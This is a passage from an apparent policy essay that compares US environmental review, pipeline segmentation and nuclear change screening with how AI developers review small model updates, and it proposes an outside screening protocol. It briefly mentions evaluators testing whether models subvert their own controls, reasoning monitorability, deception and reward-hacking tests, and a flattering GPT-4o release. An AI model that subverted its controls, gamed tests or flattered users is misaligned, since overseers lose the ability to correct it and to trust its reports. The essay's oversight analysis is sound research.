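Agencies' chances in court depend heavily on how much judges trust them. Agencies have won all 18 NEPA cases the Supreme Court has heard. The latest, *Seven County*, concerned a planned 88-mile railway in Utah. According to the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *NEPA Narrowed* (2025), an appeals court had faulted the Surface Transportation Board, which approved the railway, for not quantifying the effects of the additional oil and gas production that would follow. The Supreme Court overturned that ruling on 29 May 2025.

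The case did not involve a finding of insignificance, because the Board had written a full statement. But the Court told judges to defer to agencies on what to study and how deeply, and it allowed agencies to draw "manageable lines" around what they examine. Lower courts have since applied that instruction to short reviews too.

*Seven County* seems to have had an immediate effect. Agencies won 92% of the appeals decided after it in 2025, according to Danko and colleagues. They won 71% over the whole year, so they must have won a little under 60% before the decision. There were only about 30 appeals, so some of the increase may be chance.

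But the judges' own explanations also describe a limited role for courts. Bloomberg Government's *Environmentalists Push Reluctant Courts to Probe Permit Reviews* quotes the appeals court in Washington, D.C., as saying that the era of searching review "is over—or at least it should be." The Ninth Circuit, which covers most of the western states, called its role "a limited one" when it upheld a logging project in Oregon. Environmental groups have still won some cases in district courts.

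Agencies had almost certainly finished the reviews in these appeals before the Supreme Court ruled in *Seven County*, so they can't have improved their work in response to it. Judges changed how closely they examined the reviews. The number of overturned decisions therefore depends on the court's standard as well as the agency's work.

The same would be true of any comparison between legal systems. California's fair argument test is much harder on authorities than the English approach. If authorities in both places made equally good decisions and faced the same challenges, California's courts would overturn far more of those decisions.

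### Why a reversal rate is not an error rate

Suppose agencies make 10,000 findings of insignificance, objectors challenge 1% of them, and courts overturn 25% of those challenged. Courts would then have overturned 25 findings and upheld 75, and would not have reviewed the other 9,900. These figures are invented, but they are not far from the real ones for environmental assessments.

If an agency makes 10,000 decisions and courts overturn 25 of the 100 that are challenged, its overall error rate could be 0.25% or 25%, depending on the decisions nobody challenged. If objectors had already found every bad decision, courts would overturn none of the other 9,900. If the unchallenged decisions were as weak as the challenged ones, courts would overturn another 2,475. Without a review of those decisions, neither an agency citing the lower rate nor an opponent citing the higher one can show that its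 figure is right.

The number of reversals may not rise when an agency gets worse. Suppose two agencies each make 10,000 negative decisions, and the first makes 100 serious mistakes while the second makes 1,000. If objectors can afford only 100 suits against each agency, and pick cases they think they have about a one in four chance of winning, courts will reverse about 25 decisions by each, even though the second made ten times as many serious mistakes.

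Adelman and Glicksman cite a well-known argument by the economists George Priest and Benjamin Klein that litigants estimate their chances before they go to court, so the disputes that get there are not a random sample. An agency that has made an obvious mistake has good reason to settle, and an objector with little money has good reason not to challenge a clearly sound decision. The cases left for a judge will tend to be the doubtful ones, however good or bad the agency's decisions are overall.

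Win and loss rates leave out an unknown number of agency mistakes because some cases settle. Under George W. Bush, 40% of the district court cases that Adelman and Glicksman sampled ended in a settlement or dismissal, compared with 29% under Barack Obama. Adelman and Glicksman think the Bush administration settled more often because it complied less well and had weaker cases to defend. If they are right, some of the worst decisions were settled and so never counted as losses. Counting every settlement in Ruple and Race's figures as a loss would raise the agencies' losses from 19% of outcomes to 31%. That would overcount, since people also settle to save time, but the true figure could be anywhere in between.

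The cost of suing keeps other cases out of court. There is no government-wide record of what NEPA litigation costs, but the median case in Adelman and Glicksman's sample took 23 months, and the median case in which the objector won on at least one point took two and a half years. Courts granted a temporary order in only 128 of the suits filed between 2001 and 2013, so a project could go ahead before the objector won. Environmental organisations filed about 70% of the district court cases in the sample, and individuals filed only 5%. Harm to a few people with no organisation supporting them is much less likely to reach a judge.

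Delay would be a worse problem for AI, because a ruling after 23 months would usually concern a model that its developer had replaced several times.

The result also depends on who hears the case. Plaintiffs were almost twice as likely to win before a judge appointed by a Democratic president as before one appointed by a Republican, and two and a half times as likely in the Ninth Circuit as elsewhere. Environmental groups won 45% of their district court cases under Bush and 24% under Obama, and agencies may have done worse reviews under Bush, as the settlements suggest. Win rates may therefore partly reflect the quality of the reviews, but they also vary with the judge's politics, which should not affect the finding of whether a project will harm the environment.

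Finally, a court can overturn a finding that was correct. This happened to the Forest Service's Smokey Project, a plan to thin and burn about 7,000 acres of forest in California to reduce wildfire risk. In 2012 the Service found that the project would have no significant impact. An environmental group sued the following year on behalf of the northern spotted owl, a threatened species. In February 2017 a court ruled that the Service had not looked hard enough at the owl's habitat or at alternatives, and halted the project. The Service supplied more information, the same court accepted it in March 2018, and an appeals court agreed in June 2019.

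The 2017 ruling appears in the statistics as a loss for the agency, although the courts eventually allowed the Service to go ahead. They approved the Service's explanation rather than its prediction, and nobody showed whether its original conclusion about the owl was right or wrong. In 2020, before the work had properly begun, the largest wildfire in California's history burned the whole site.

The Breakthrough Institute argues that the lawsuit probably harmed the owl's habitat more than the project would have. This may be true of the 7,000 acres, but the fire covered more than a million, and the Institute concedes that nobody can tell how much the delay contributed to it. The Institute also chose this example to argue for reform. Still, the case is a fair warning that a needless review can itself harm the environment.

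Each side in the American debate has used the low rates to support its own view. Ruple and Race argue that one lawsuit in 450 decisions shows that litigation is not a serious burden, and that the relatively high success rate of environmental groups shows that they choose their cases carefully. The Breakthrough Institute concludes from how often agencies win that the lawsuits mostly cause pointless delay. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Revisiting Pro-NEPA Studies* accepts the data of Ruple and Race and of Adelman and Glicksman but uses the data to argue for reform.

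Biber's reply to the Breakthrough Institute, *Another Attempt to Measure NEPA's Impact* (Legal Planet, 2025), applies to all of them. He argues that we can learn very little from success rates alone about the merits of the cases or the value of the law. The threat of a lawsuit may also improve projects that never reach a court, and a study of litigated projects can't detect that. An agency could have a low reversal rate because it expects challenges to weak findings and so writes few of them, or because nobody is watching it.

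Biber would like researchers to pick an important category of project, such as power lines, and follow every proposal through review and any litigation. That would replace guesses about how many decisions agencies make, and how often objectors challenge them, with actual counts. But only full studies of a sample of unchallenged findings could show how many of those findings were wrong.

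## Splitting a project, and changing a model in small steps

Checking findings of insignificance one at a time would still miss cases where several projects each do little harm but together do a lot. American courts call it segmentation when an agency divides one project into parts and judges each part too small to need a full assessment. AI developers run the same risk when they release a series of small updates.

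### A road and the timber at the end of it

The Ninth Circuit's *Thomas v. Peterson* (1985) concerned a gravel road into a roadless part of the Nezperce National Forest in Idaho. The Forest Service wanted the road so that loggers could reach timber it planned to sell. It assessed the road by itself and found in February 1981 that it would have no significant impact. It then assessed three timber sales, one at a time, with the same result. None of the four assessments considered the combined effect of the road and the logging.

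Ranchers, outfitters, conservation groups and others sued. The district court sided with the Forest Service, reasoning that a study of the road and the sales together "would require needless speculation." In *Thomas v. Peterson*, the appeals court reversed and required a full environmental impact statement covering both, because the sales could not go ahead without the road and nobody would have built the road except for the sales. A regional official had written that the next sales would depend on the early completion of parts of the road.

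The dates also count against the speculation argument. When the Forest Service's chief rejected the final internal appeal against the road on 24 November 1981, the agency already knew a good deal about what the road was for, having approved the first sale the day before.

Mutual dependence is a clear test when the facts are this plain, but judges can still disagree about it. In 1986 a district court cited *Thomas* and decided that another Forest Service road, in the Yaak area of Montana, was not connected to the timber sales there (reprinted in Environmental Law Reporter, 1986). Two years later the Ninth Circuit held that the Service had broken the law over the road and the related sales (*Save the Yaak Comm. v. Block*, Environmental Law Reporter, 1988).

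### A pipeline in four parts

Dependence is harder to judge when each part does something useful. Between 2010 and 2013, the Tennessee Gas Pipeline Company laid a wider pipe beside the eastern part of its gas line from western Pennsylvania to New Jersey, in four projects of about 130, 7, 40 and 8 miles. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which licenses such pipelines, reviewed each project separately. When it assessed the 40-mile project, it ignored the other three and recommended a finding of no significant impact. Objectors calculated that this project cleared 265 acres of forest and that the four together permanently deforested 628 acres.

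In *Delaware Riverkeeper Network v. Federal Energy Regulatory Commission* (2014), the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled against the commission. The judges asked whether the project had logical end points and whether it had "substantial independent utility", meaning it would be worth building even if nobody built the other projects.

FERC argued that the project met this test because the company had signed up customers for the extra capacity. The judges pointed out that gas entered at one end of the line and passed through every section before anybody took it out, so the 40-mile project had no customers of its own. The project also depended financially on the first one. It added almost six times as much capacity per mile as the first, largely because the company had already done the expensive work in the first. The company had also asked to combine the two projects' costs when it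 set its prices.

FERC said only that no end point was more logical than another. The judges replied that, by this reasoning, FERC could have approved the pipeline in one-foot sections.

The court sent the case back to FERC in June 2014, after the company had finished building. Judge Brown, who agreed with the result, thought the ruling could now lead only to a more thorough study of cumulative impacts. She would have decided the case on FERC's failure to study those impacts, and Judge Silberman agreed that this was the stronger ground.

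In a cumulative study, the agency identifies the area a project will affect and the harm it expects there, then adds the effects of other past, present and reasonably foreseeable projects in the same area. Nobody has to decide where one project ends and the next begins. FERC had said only that the other projects were not expected to contribute much.

### When courts allow separate reviews

Tennessee Gas said that when it started the first project, it did not know it was beginning a series. The judges accepted that this might be true, but it did not change their decision. By the time FERC approved the 40-mile project, the company had finished the first project and applied for the other two, so FERC could see how they fitted together. The rule therefore covers honest staged work as well as deliberate splitting. That is sensible, because intentions are hard to prove and the work clears the same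 amount of forest either way.

A rule that ignores intentions needs limits, or an agency could never finish a review. The D.C. Circuit describes several, including that agencies don't have to review projects nobody has proposed. In an earlier case, judges let planners who had dropped a longer subway line review a shorter one by itself, because it would be useful anyway. In another, the court allowed a separate review of about 16 miles of motorway widening in Maryland. Every stretch of a road network helps traffic on the others, so if mutual benefit were enough to connect projects, no road project could be reviewed separately.

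Timing also matters. If the first section of the pipeline had been in service for ten years before the company proposed the next, the judges would have taken the gap as evidence that each section was useful on its own.

American agencies probably have more freedom now than these cases suggest. Both appeals courts relied on the Council on Environmental Quality's definition of connected actions, and the Council has since withdrawn its regulations. Part of the rule doesn't depend on those regulations, because the Supreme Court established it two years before they were issued. The Court held in 1976 that an agency must consider proposals together if they are pending at the same time and will have a cumulative effect on a region. But since *Seven County*, judges are likely to defer more to an agency's view of which projects belong together.

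### Why updates need a cumulative test

Independent utility would be a poor test for model updates because almost every update has it. For example, a version with a friendlier tone is worth releasing whether or not another version follows. A developer could therefore justify having each update reviewed separately, no matter how many it planned.

A cumulative test suits models better, and it is easier to apply to a model than to a forest, where FERC would have had to add up the damage from four projects. The latest version of a model usually contains the effects of earlier training, so a developer can measure the combined change by comparing that version with an old one, though the result depends on which old version the developer chooses.

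Suppose a developer must do a full safety review when a model's effective compute has grown fourfold, and each update multiplies it by 1.4. The table shows the growth the developer would measure from three different baselines. In the last column, the developer publishes a short analysis after every fourth update and uses that version as its new baseline.

| Update | Since the last full review | Since the preceding version | Since the last short analysis |
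|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| 2 | 2.0 | 1.4 | 2.0 |
| 3 | 2.7 | 1.4 | 2.7 |
| 4 | 3.8 | 1.4 | 3.8 (short analysis) |
| 5 | 5.4 (full review) | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| 6 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 2.0 |

The fifth update meets the trigger if the change is measured from the last full review. No update ever meets it if each change is measured from the preceding version, or if the developer keeps publishing its short analyses on time. In either case, the model would have 57 times its original effective compute after twelve updates without another full review.

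### The baselines in current frameworks

No current framework uses a fourfold trigger, but the same thing can happen with a word like "significantly". Google measures change from the last fully assessed version, as Anthropic did in 2025, so small steps add up.

Anthropic's current rule on analyses between Risk Reports is closer to the last column of the table, because a model joins the baseline after any public analysis of its relevant risks, even in a system card. There is no sign that Anthropic has used short analyses to keep new models below the trigger, and many of its system cards are long. Its regular Risk Reports also limit the problem, because they are due whether or not a model has met the trigger. Anthropic promises to justify any decision to analyse similar models together in those reports.

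OpenAI's Preparedness Framework mostly avoids the problem of small updates adding up, because it uses absolute thresholds. A model that can do what the High level describes counts as High, however many updates it took to get there. This worked for OpenAI's coding models. According to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5.2 System Card*, GPT-5.2-Codex was very capable in cybersecurity but did not reach High. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) and a later card show that OpenAI treated the next version as High in both biology and cybersecurity.

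Absolute thresholds help only if the developer tests often enough to notice when a model crosses one, and a model can become more dangerous between High and Critical without crossing one. The thresholds also don't cover everyday safety, such as how a model responds to someone in distress. OpenAI usually checks this by comparing a new model with its immediate predecessor.

### What OpenAI retested in the GPT-5 series

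The GPT-5 series is the best public record of a frontier model changing in small steps. OpenAI described the safeguards for GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.3 Instant as "largely the same" as those for earlier models, but it still published new test results for all of them. The table covers six releases, including three described in OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025), *GPT-5.3 Instant System Card* (2026) and *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026). "Instant" models answer quickly, while "Thinking" models reason at length before answering.

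| Release | Main baseline | Everyday safety results | Assessment of severe risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Instant update, 3 October 2025 | August version | Forbidden content, jailbreaks, images, factual errors | None published |
| GPT-5.1, 12 November 2025 | August and October versions of Instant; GPT-5 Thinking | Forbidden content, jailbreaks, images, early trials with users | Ratings only |
| GPT-5.2, 11 December 2025 | GPT-5.1 | The same kinds of test, plus health, deception, bias and others | Ratings and test results |
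| GPT-5.3 Instant, 3 March 2026 | GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.2 Instant | Forbidden content, long conversations about mental health, health advice | None published |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking, 5 March 2026 | GPT-5.2 Thinking | Broad, with a new jailbreak test | Ratings and test results |
| GPT-5.5 Instant, 5 May 2026 | GPT-5.3 Instant | Broad | Ratings and test results |

OpenAI announced the October update in its *Model Release Notes* on the day of release and said it was meant to help people in distress. It published the safety comparison 24 days later. The new version did better on 12 of 13 kinds of forbidden content. On conversations with signs of psychosis, delusions or mania, the share of acceptable responses rose from 27% to 93%. OpenAI created that test for this launch and ran it on the August version afterwards, but did not say when it tested the October version. It may have done so before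 release and only published the results later.

OpenAI published no severe-risk tests for the October update. This is easy to defend because the update was mainly about emotional support, and OpenAI already applied its biological safeguards to the more capable GPT-5 Thinking.

The omission is harder to judge for GPT-5.3 Instant. Two months later, OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) described the first Instant model that the company treated as High in biology and cybersecurity. Outsiders can't tell how close GPT-5.3 Instant had come to that level. OpenAI may have tested it without publishing the results, or reasoned that it was weaker than models the company had already assessed. But OpenAI already treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High in both areas, so GPT-5.3 Instant could have been weaker than that model and still been High.

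### How the baseline changes the result

GPT-5.1 Instant gave acceptable responses in 88% of the difficult mental health conversations, compared with 25% for the August version and 94% for the October version. OpenAI published both comparisons and acknowledged the regression. If it had compared the model only with the August version, it would have reported a large improvement and missed the decline since October.

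Tests of whether people can catch misbehaviour by reading a model's written reasoning showed the opposite. GPT-5.4 Thinking did slightly better than its predecessor, GPT-5.2 Thinking, but somewhat worse than the original GPT-5 Thinking, so a comparison with GPT-5.2 alone would have looked reassuring. OpenAI added the GPT-5.2 results to that model's card on 24 April 2026, more than four months after its release. They showed that the decline had begun by GPT-5.2, though OpenAI attributes part of it to flaws in the tests.

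A slow decline is clearest in a test of sexual content involving minors. In its card for GPT-5.5 Instant, OpenAI gives results for four generations of Instant models:

| Model | Acceptable responses |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 Instant | 92.4% |
| GPT-5.2 Instant | 90.8% |
| GPT-5.3 Instant | 84.5% |
| GPT-5.5 Instant | 81.0% |

OpenAI checked only the last step for statistical significance. It found that the 3.5-point fall was not significant and called the two models comparable. Over the whole series, though, unacceptable responses rose from 7.6% to 19.0%.

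The card doesn't give the number of conversations in this test, so readers can't check whether the whole decline is significant. If the models' results were independent, a fall of 11.4 points would be significant with about 70 conversations per model, but a fall of 3.5 points would need about 890. OpenAI's test compares answers to the same conversations, so it would probably need fewer. Either way, over a wide range of test sizes, OpenAI could detect the whole decline but not the last step.

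The largest single fall, 6.3 points, came with GPT-5.3 Instant. OpenAI reported in March that this model had become worse on sexual content, but the model's card had no separate result for content involving minors. That result appeared in May, by which time OpenAI was checking significance only against GPT-5.3 Instant.

These scores don't measure how often real users see such responses, because OpenAI chose conversations that earlier models had handled badly and ran the tests without ChatGPT's extra safeguards. Some other scores improved over the four generations, including those for self-harm and nonviolent crime. OpenAI deserves credit for publishing the scores for all four generations side by side, since nobody outside the company could otherwise have seen the decline.

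Readers can't reconstruct the record by taking one score from each card. The August version of GPT-5 Instant scored 51% for avoiding unhealthy emotional dependence in the October document and 69% in OpenAI's November one. The model was the same, so the test or the grading must have changed. In a March 2026 card, OpenAI replaced its jailbreak test with a harder one. In a section of that card updated on 24 April, it said it would drop two tests of written reasoning until it had fixed them. These are good reasons to change a test, but scores from before and after each change can't be compared unless the developer reruns the old models.

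### Changes between the cards

OpenAI also makes changes too small to get a new model name. It rewrote GPT-5.2 Instant's default personality in the system prompt on 22 January 2026, and updated the style or tone of its Instant models on 10 February, 16 March and 28 May. OpenAI's release notes include no safety results for these four changes.

A change of style can have side effects. In June 2025 OpenAI released a version of o4-mini meant to improve the length of answers, but withdrew it in less than a week because automated monitoring had detected an increase in flagged content.

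These small changes can also move the baseline, because OpenAI compares a new model with the latest version of its predecessor. If the February update had made GPT-5.2 Instant less safe, the March card would have compared GPT-5.3 Instant with that less safe version. There is no evidence that this happened, but a reader of the card could not rule it out.

None of this looks like deliberate splitting. OpenAI announces and dates its updates, and each has an obvious purpose. The company seems to be in the position that Tennessee Gas described, taking one useful step after another without a plan for the whole series. OpenAI writes in *GPT-5.5 Instant* (2026) that because hundreds of millions of people use the model, "small improvements make a big difference." Small losses of safety would also make a big difference, for the same reason.

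### What it would cost to catch gradual change

The most direct remedy is for the developer to compare every update with a fixed baseline, the last version that had a full review. In the worked example, this leads to one full review every five updates, which averages $400,000 per update at the earlier invented price of $2 million per review. The developer also has to keep the old version working and retest it whenever a test changes.

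The developer should compare each update with the version in service as well as with a fixed baseline. A model can lose its recent gains and still look much better than an old version, as the results for GPT-5.1 Instant show. The extra comparison means more testing and more false alarms. If each comparison has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one across both is up to 10%.

A cumulative log would list every change since the last full review, including changes to prompts, tools, safeguards and access. OpenAI's release notes are already a partial log, so keeping a full one should take little extra work, though a company might not want to publish every detail. The log should also record unintended changes. On 10 January 2026, OpenAI shortened two of the thinking-time settings for GPT-5.2 Thinking and accidentally shortened a third, which it restored 25 days later. If software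 had recorded the settings automatically, OpenAI could have found the mistake on the first day.

But the entries in a log have no common unit, so a friendlier tone, a web browser and a looser filter can't be added up to a single number. Testers can use the log to choose which combinations to examine, but they still have to test the model as a whole. OpenAI learned this from the flattering version of GPT-4o, which combined several changes that had each looked beneficial.

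With a time limit, the developer repeats the full review after a set period even if it thinks nothing important has changed. This catches changes that nobody noticed or wrote down. But the limit has to suit the pace of updates. If the developer in the example releases one update a month, effective compute can grow 7.5-fold between reviews with a six-month limit, compared with 3.8-fold with a four-month limit. A short limit means reviewing some models that have barely changed. It can also lead to rushed testing, which is the reason Anthropic gave for extending its interval from three months to six.

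In the pipeline case, the D.C. Circuit would have seen a long gap between projects as a reason to review them separately. But when a model keeps changing, a long gap since the last full review is a reason to repeat it, because the old results are for a version that is less and less like the one in use.

The remaining remedy is to review several planned releases together, as the Ninth Circuit required for the road and the timber sales. This works well when the developer plans to change a model's settings or tools but not its weights. For example, OpenAI tested GPT-5.5 Instant's cybersecurity skills with much more reasoning than the model uses in ChatGPT, so it will already have relevant results if it later lets the model reason for longer.

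Joint review works less well for further training. A developer can't test a model that it hasn't trained yet, so the objection about needless speculation is stronger here than it was for the timber sales. The developer could wait until all the versions were ready, but if it finished one a month and reviewed four together, the first would wait three months. The same delay to the October 2025 update would have left people in distress with the worse model until January. The developer could make an exception for urgent improvements, but somebody would have to decide which updates were urgent.

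## Designing a screening decision the developer does not control

Somebody has to decide which updates are urgent, which are trivial and which need a full safety review, but it doesn't have to be the developer. A developer can keep the decision and write down its reasons for others to check. A fixed list can classify updates in advance. An outside body can let the developer decide and step in when it disagrees, or it can decide every case itself. People with no official role can ask for a second decision. Regulators in other fields use all of these designs, often in combination.

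### How nuclear operators screen their own changes

The operator of an American nuclear plant doesn't always need the regulator's permission to replace a pump or rewrite a procedure. It screens the change itself under a federal rule, 10 CFR 50.59 (eCFR, *Changes, tests, and experiments*). The operator compares the change with the plant's safety analysis report, which describes the plant and the accidents already evaluated. If the change meets any of eight criteria, the operator must get a licence amendment from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) before making it.

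Four of the criteria cover more than minimal increases in the likelihood or consequences of an accident, or of a malfunction in important equipment. Two others cover new types of accident and malfunctions with a new result. One protects the design limits on the barriers that contain radioactive material. The last covers departures from the methods used in the safety analysis, so an operator can't switch to a more favorable calculation without approval. AI developers have no such constraint. OpenAI had good reasons for replacing its jailbreak test in March 2026, but it didn't need anyone's permission.

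If the operator finds that no criterion applies and the technical specifications in its licence stay the same, it can make the change immediately. It must keep a written evaluation of why no amendment was necessary. At least every 24 months, it must send the NRC a brief description of each change with a summary of the evaluation. *Changes, Tests and Experiments* (2001), the guidance on the rule in the NRC's inspection manual, clarifies which changes need a written evaluation and which need prior approval, so an inspector can hold the operator to a standard it didn't write.

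The nuclear arrangement suits AI in one respect, because a developer, like a plant operator, knows its system best and may make many small changes. But two of its features would be dangerous to copy. First, if developers reported every 24 months, an outside body would learn of most AI updates after the developer had replaced the model several times. Second, the baseline moves, because the safety analysis report is treated as including changes the operator has already cleared. Read literally, the rule would let an operator make a series of minimal increases in risk, each measured from a slightly riskier plant. The limits on the radiation barriers would stop some of this added risk, much as OpenAI's absolute thresholds do.

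The NRC has proposed loosening the rule. *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* would let operators use numerical risk estimates to show that an increase in the likelihood of an accident or malfunction is minimal. They could also change some methods of evaluation without NRC review if they adopted an acceptable programme for validating their models. Using numerical estimates may be an improvement, since "minimal" is about as vague as "significantly more capable". Letting operators change methods without review would weaken the criterion most worth copying. The proposal follows a presidential order of May 2025 for a "wholesale revision" of the NRC's regulations, and the NRC expects the package to save itself and the industry $1.86 billion. So criteria may become less strict over time even when an outside regulator writes them.

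### Other ways to divide the decision

A fixed list is the fastest design. In England, regulations from 2015 raised the size at which authorities should screen a housing project to more than 150 homes or five hectares, according to Owen. A builder can check those numbers quickly, but can also keep a project just below the threshold to avoid screening. A list based on training computation would have the same weakness. To capture this design, an industry needs to influence officials only when they write or revise the list.

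A call-in power leaves the first decision with whoever makes it now and lets an outside body take over particular cases. In England, the minister can issue a screening direction without being asked. This takes little work, because the minister can ignore most projects. The drawback is that when an overworked body doesn't step in, others can't tell whether it agreed with the decision or never examined it. In the two cases that Owen's firm handled, developers also got the minister to remove assessments that councils had ordered. A call-in power over AI updates should therefore let the outside body add a review but not remove one.

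An independent body can instead decide every case. An English council does this when a private company wants to open a quarry, and the NRC does it for nuclear changes that meet its criteria. The body needs access to nearly everything the developer knows and staff who can understand it, and the project has to wait for their decision. Industry can gradually capture a specialised body, because the body tends to hire from the industry it oversees and to depend on it for data. Politicians can also rewrite the body's instructions, as the order to the NRC shows.

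Petitions let people whom the officials overlooked take part. James Kenyon got a second decision on 150 homes in Yorkshire about three months after asking for it. But a petition may achieve little if the project goes ahead while it is pending. Owen describes a case in Cornwall where the council decided that a minerals project needed a full assessment, then granted permission without one while a request for the minister's direction was still outstanding. The High Court quashed the permission.

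Petitioners would have a harder time with AI, because they often don't know that a developer has updated a model or what the tests found. A company might also file petitions to slow down a competitor. The body could discourage this by requiring evidence, such as a test result that others can reproduce.

| Design | Working example | Speed | Information needed | Cost | Route to capture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
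| Developer decides and records its reasons | Nuclear operators under 10 CFR 50.59 | Immediate | The developer already has it | Low: paperwork and inspections | The developer gains from finding a change minimal |
| Fixed list | England's 150-home threshold | Minutes | A few facts that anyone can check | Very low | Industry influences the list when officials write it |
| Developer decides, outside body can call the case in | English minister acting without a request (there, the council decides first) | Fast, unless the body steps in | A notice of every change | Low to moderate | The body has too few staff, or too little nerve, to step in |
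| Independent body decides | NRC licence amendments | Slow, since the change must wait | Almost everything the developer knows | High | The body depends on the industry for staff and data |
| Outsiders petition for a second decision | English residents writing to the minister | About three months in Kenyon's case | Enough for an outsider to make a case | Falls partly on petitioners | Rich petitioners, including rivals, use it most |

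### What outsiders can do at AI companies now

AI companies have so far given outsiders a closer look at their work but no part in the decision, an approach that differs from all five designs.

Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that it had started giving a team from METR employee-like access. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), the six METR employees have company equipment and desks, and can use internal tools much as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams do. Anthropic can't veto their findings, but it can require redactions in predefined categories of sensitive information, and it decides what falls within those categories.

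METR has already used its access to disagree with Anthropic. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published on 5 November 2026, METR agreed that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models of mid-July were low, but found it plausible that those models had crossed the company's early-warning threshold. A screening body would give this kind of second opinion, but it would have to be much faster than METR, whose review came almost four months after the date of the models it described.

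A second opinion also has no automatic effect. Anthropic's policy requires a full external review only if Anthropic itself concludes that a model has crossed its threshold for automated research, so an outsider's conclusion can't trigger that review.

The programme that OpenAI announced on 16 November gives four organisations narrower tasks:

- Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, is sending six people for four months. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) explains that they will investigate whether models try to subvert the controls on themselves or their successors.
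- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning to date. It can set its own priorities, but only within that run.
- Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will spend six weeks assessing OpenAI's tests for problems such as deception and reward hacking.
- Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks this looks a lot like contract work.

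The terms in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* leave OpenAI with a good deal of control. OpenAI approves the staff, decides whether to grant further access they request, and can request redactions. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, though a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the complete findings. Transluce can also tell the public what access it requested and whether OpenAI refused.

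OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee-like access" in September, but Transluce writes that its own access is not comparable. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), the safety researcher Sydney Von Arx complains that no assessor can read the company's internal Slack messages and that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees. Apollo's assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee OpenAI has not approved in advance. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of work and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

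Under the terms they have described, none of these organisations can require a safety review of an update or hold a release. They can investigate, advise and publish, and Transluce can take a dispute to the board committee. The US government came somewhat closer in June 2026, when OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to a preview for trusted partners at the government's request. But that request concerned who could use a new model, and OpenAI decided how to test and classify the August update.

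Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not a meaningful check, because it has too little independence, too few staff and no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. Gyges quotes METR's admission that some of its employees have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and argues that an accountant with such ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit.

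Gyges is right about authority, because although Anthropic likens the METR team to resident bank examiners, those examiners work for regulators and a bank can't end their access at will. The charge about independence looks weaker than it did in September, because METR has since publicly disagreed with Anthropic about a threshold. METR also takes no payment for its assessments, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*. It still relies on the companies for access and free use of their models, so it has some reason to be selective about when it disagrees with them.

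### A protocol for AI updates

A workable protocol could leave the first decision with the developer, as the nuclear rule does, and give an outside body the power to require a review that the developer thinks unnecessary. In Europe that body could be the AI Office, which already receives Model Reports. Elsewhere, until a law creates such a body, developers could agree by contract to be bound by an independent organisation's decisions. The time limits and thresholds that follow are illustrative.

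The developer sends the body a notice of every update, including changes to prompts, tools, safeguards and access. Software could fill in most of the notice from a cumulative log. The software could also compare the settings in use with those in the last notice and raise an alarm if they differ, as they did when Anthropic's filters were off for contractors.

The developer also has to send a notice when its staff start using a new model. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that testing the final version before release could not have caught the Hugging Face break-in, which happened much earlier in development.

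Automatic categories then settle the clearest cases. Returning to a fully reviewed version, or tightening a filter, needs only a notice. A full review is compulsory in any of these cases:

- Effective compute has grown fourfold since the last full review, or four months have passed.
- The developer can't show, even with a larger test, that a severe risk has stayed within the margin it set in advance.
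- The developer wants to weaken a safeguard that the last review relied on.
- The developer wants to publish the model's weights, which it could never take back.
- Staff want to use a new model for large-scale autonomous research.

The developer decides all other cases and writes a page explaining each decision. The page lists what has changed since the last full review, which is the fixed baseline, and gives the results of the comparison, including any that got worse. It names the safeguards that the conclusion depends on and records any objections from staff or testers. If the developer has changed a test, it must retest the baseline model with the new version. This is the AI equivalent of the nuclear rule on methods.

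The body has three working days to read the page and decide whether to call the update in. If it does, the update waits for up to ten more working days while the body either clears it or orders a full review. If it doesn't, the developer can release the update and publish its reasons. The body publishes a list of the notices it has read, so people can tell whether it agreed with the developer or didn't get to the notice. Employees, embedded evaluators and other outsiders can petition the body at any time if they have evidence, and it must answer within ten working days.

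A waiting period could delay urgent fixes. An emergency route would let a developer that finds a problem in a released model fix it immediately, then notify the screening body within a day and send its reasons within a week. Permission for the emergency release would lapse after two weeks unless the update had gone through the ordinary process. Under this route, OpenAI could have withdrawn the flattering version of GPT-4o as quickly as it did.

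To discourage developers from calling everything an emergency, the body would check every use of this route. Most improvements wouldn't need it. The October 2025 update for people in distress, for example, would have waited three working days if the body had no concerns, compared with weeks for a full review.

The flattering GPT-4o update would have been a hard case for the protocol. OpenAI would have had to mention its testers' doubts in its page of reasons, and a careful reader might then have called the update in for review. But an outside body might not have thought to test for sycophancy within ten days either. The protocol would have made more difference to Anthropic's Model 2, because an outside body would have known about the model when staff began using it.

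### What random audits can find

On most of those pages, the body will see only what developers choose to write, so it should also thoroughly check a random sample of negative decisions. If 10% of negative decisions are wrong, a random sample of 30 has about a 96% chance (1 − 0.9³⁰) of containing at least one wrong decision.

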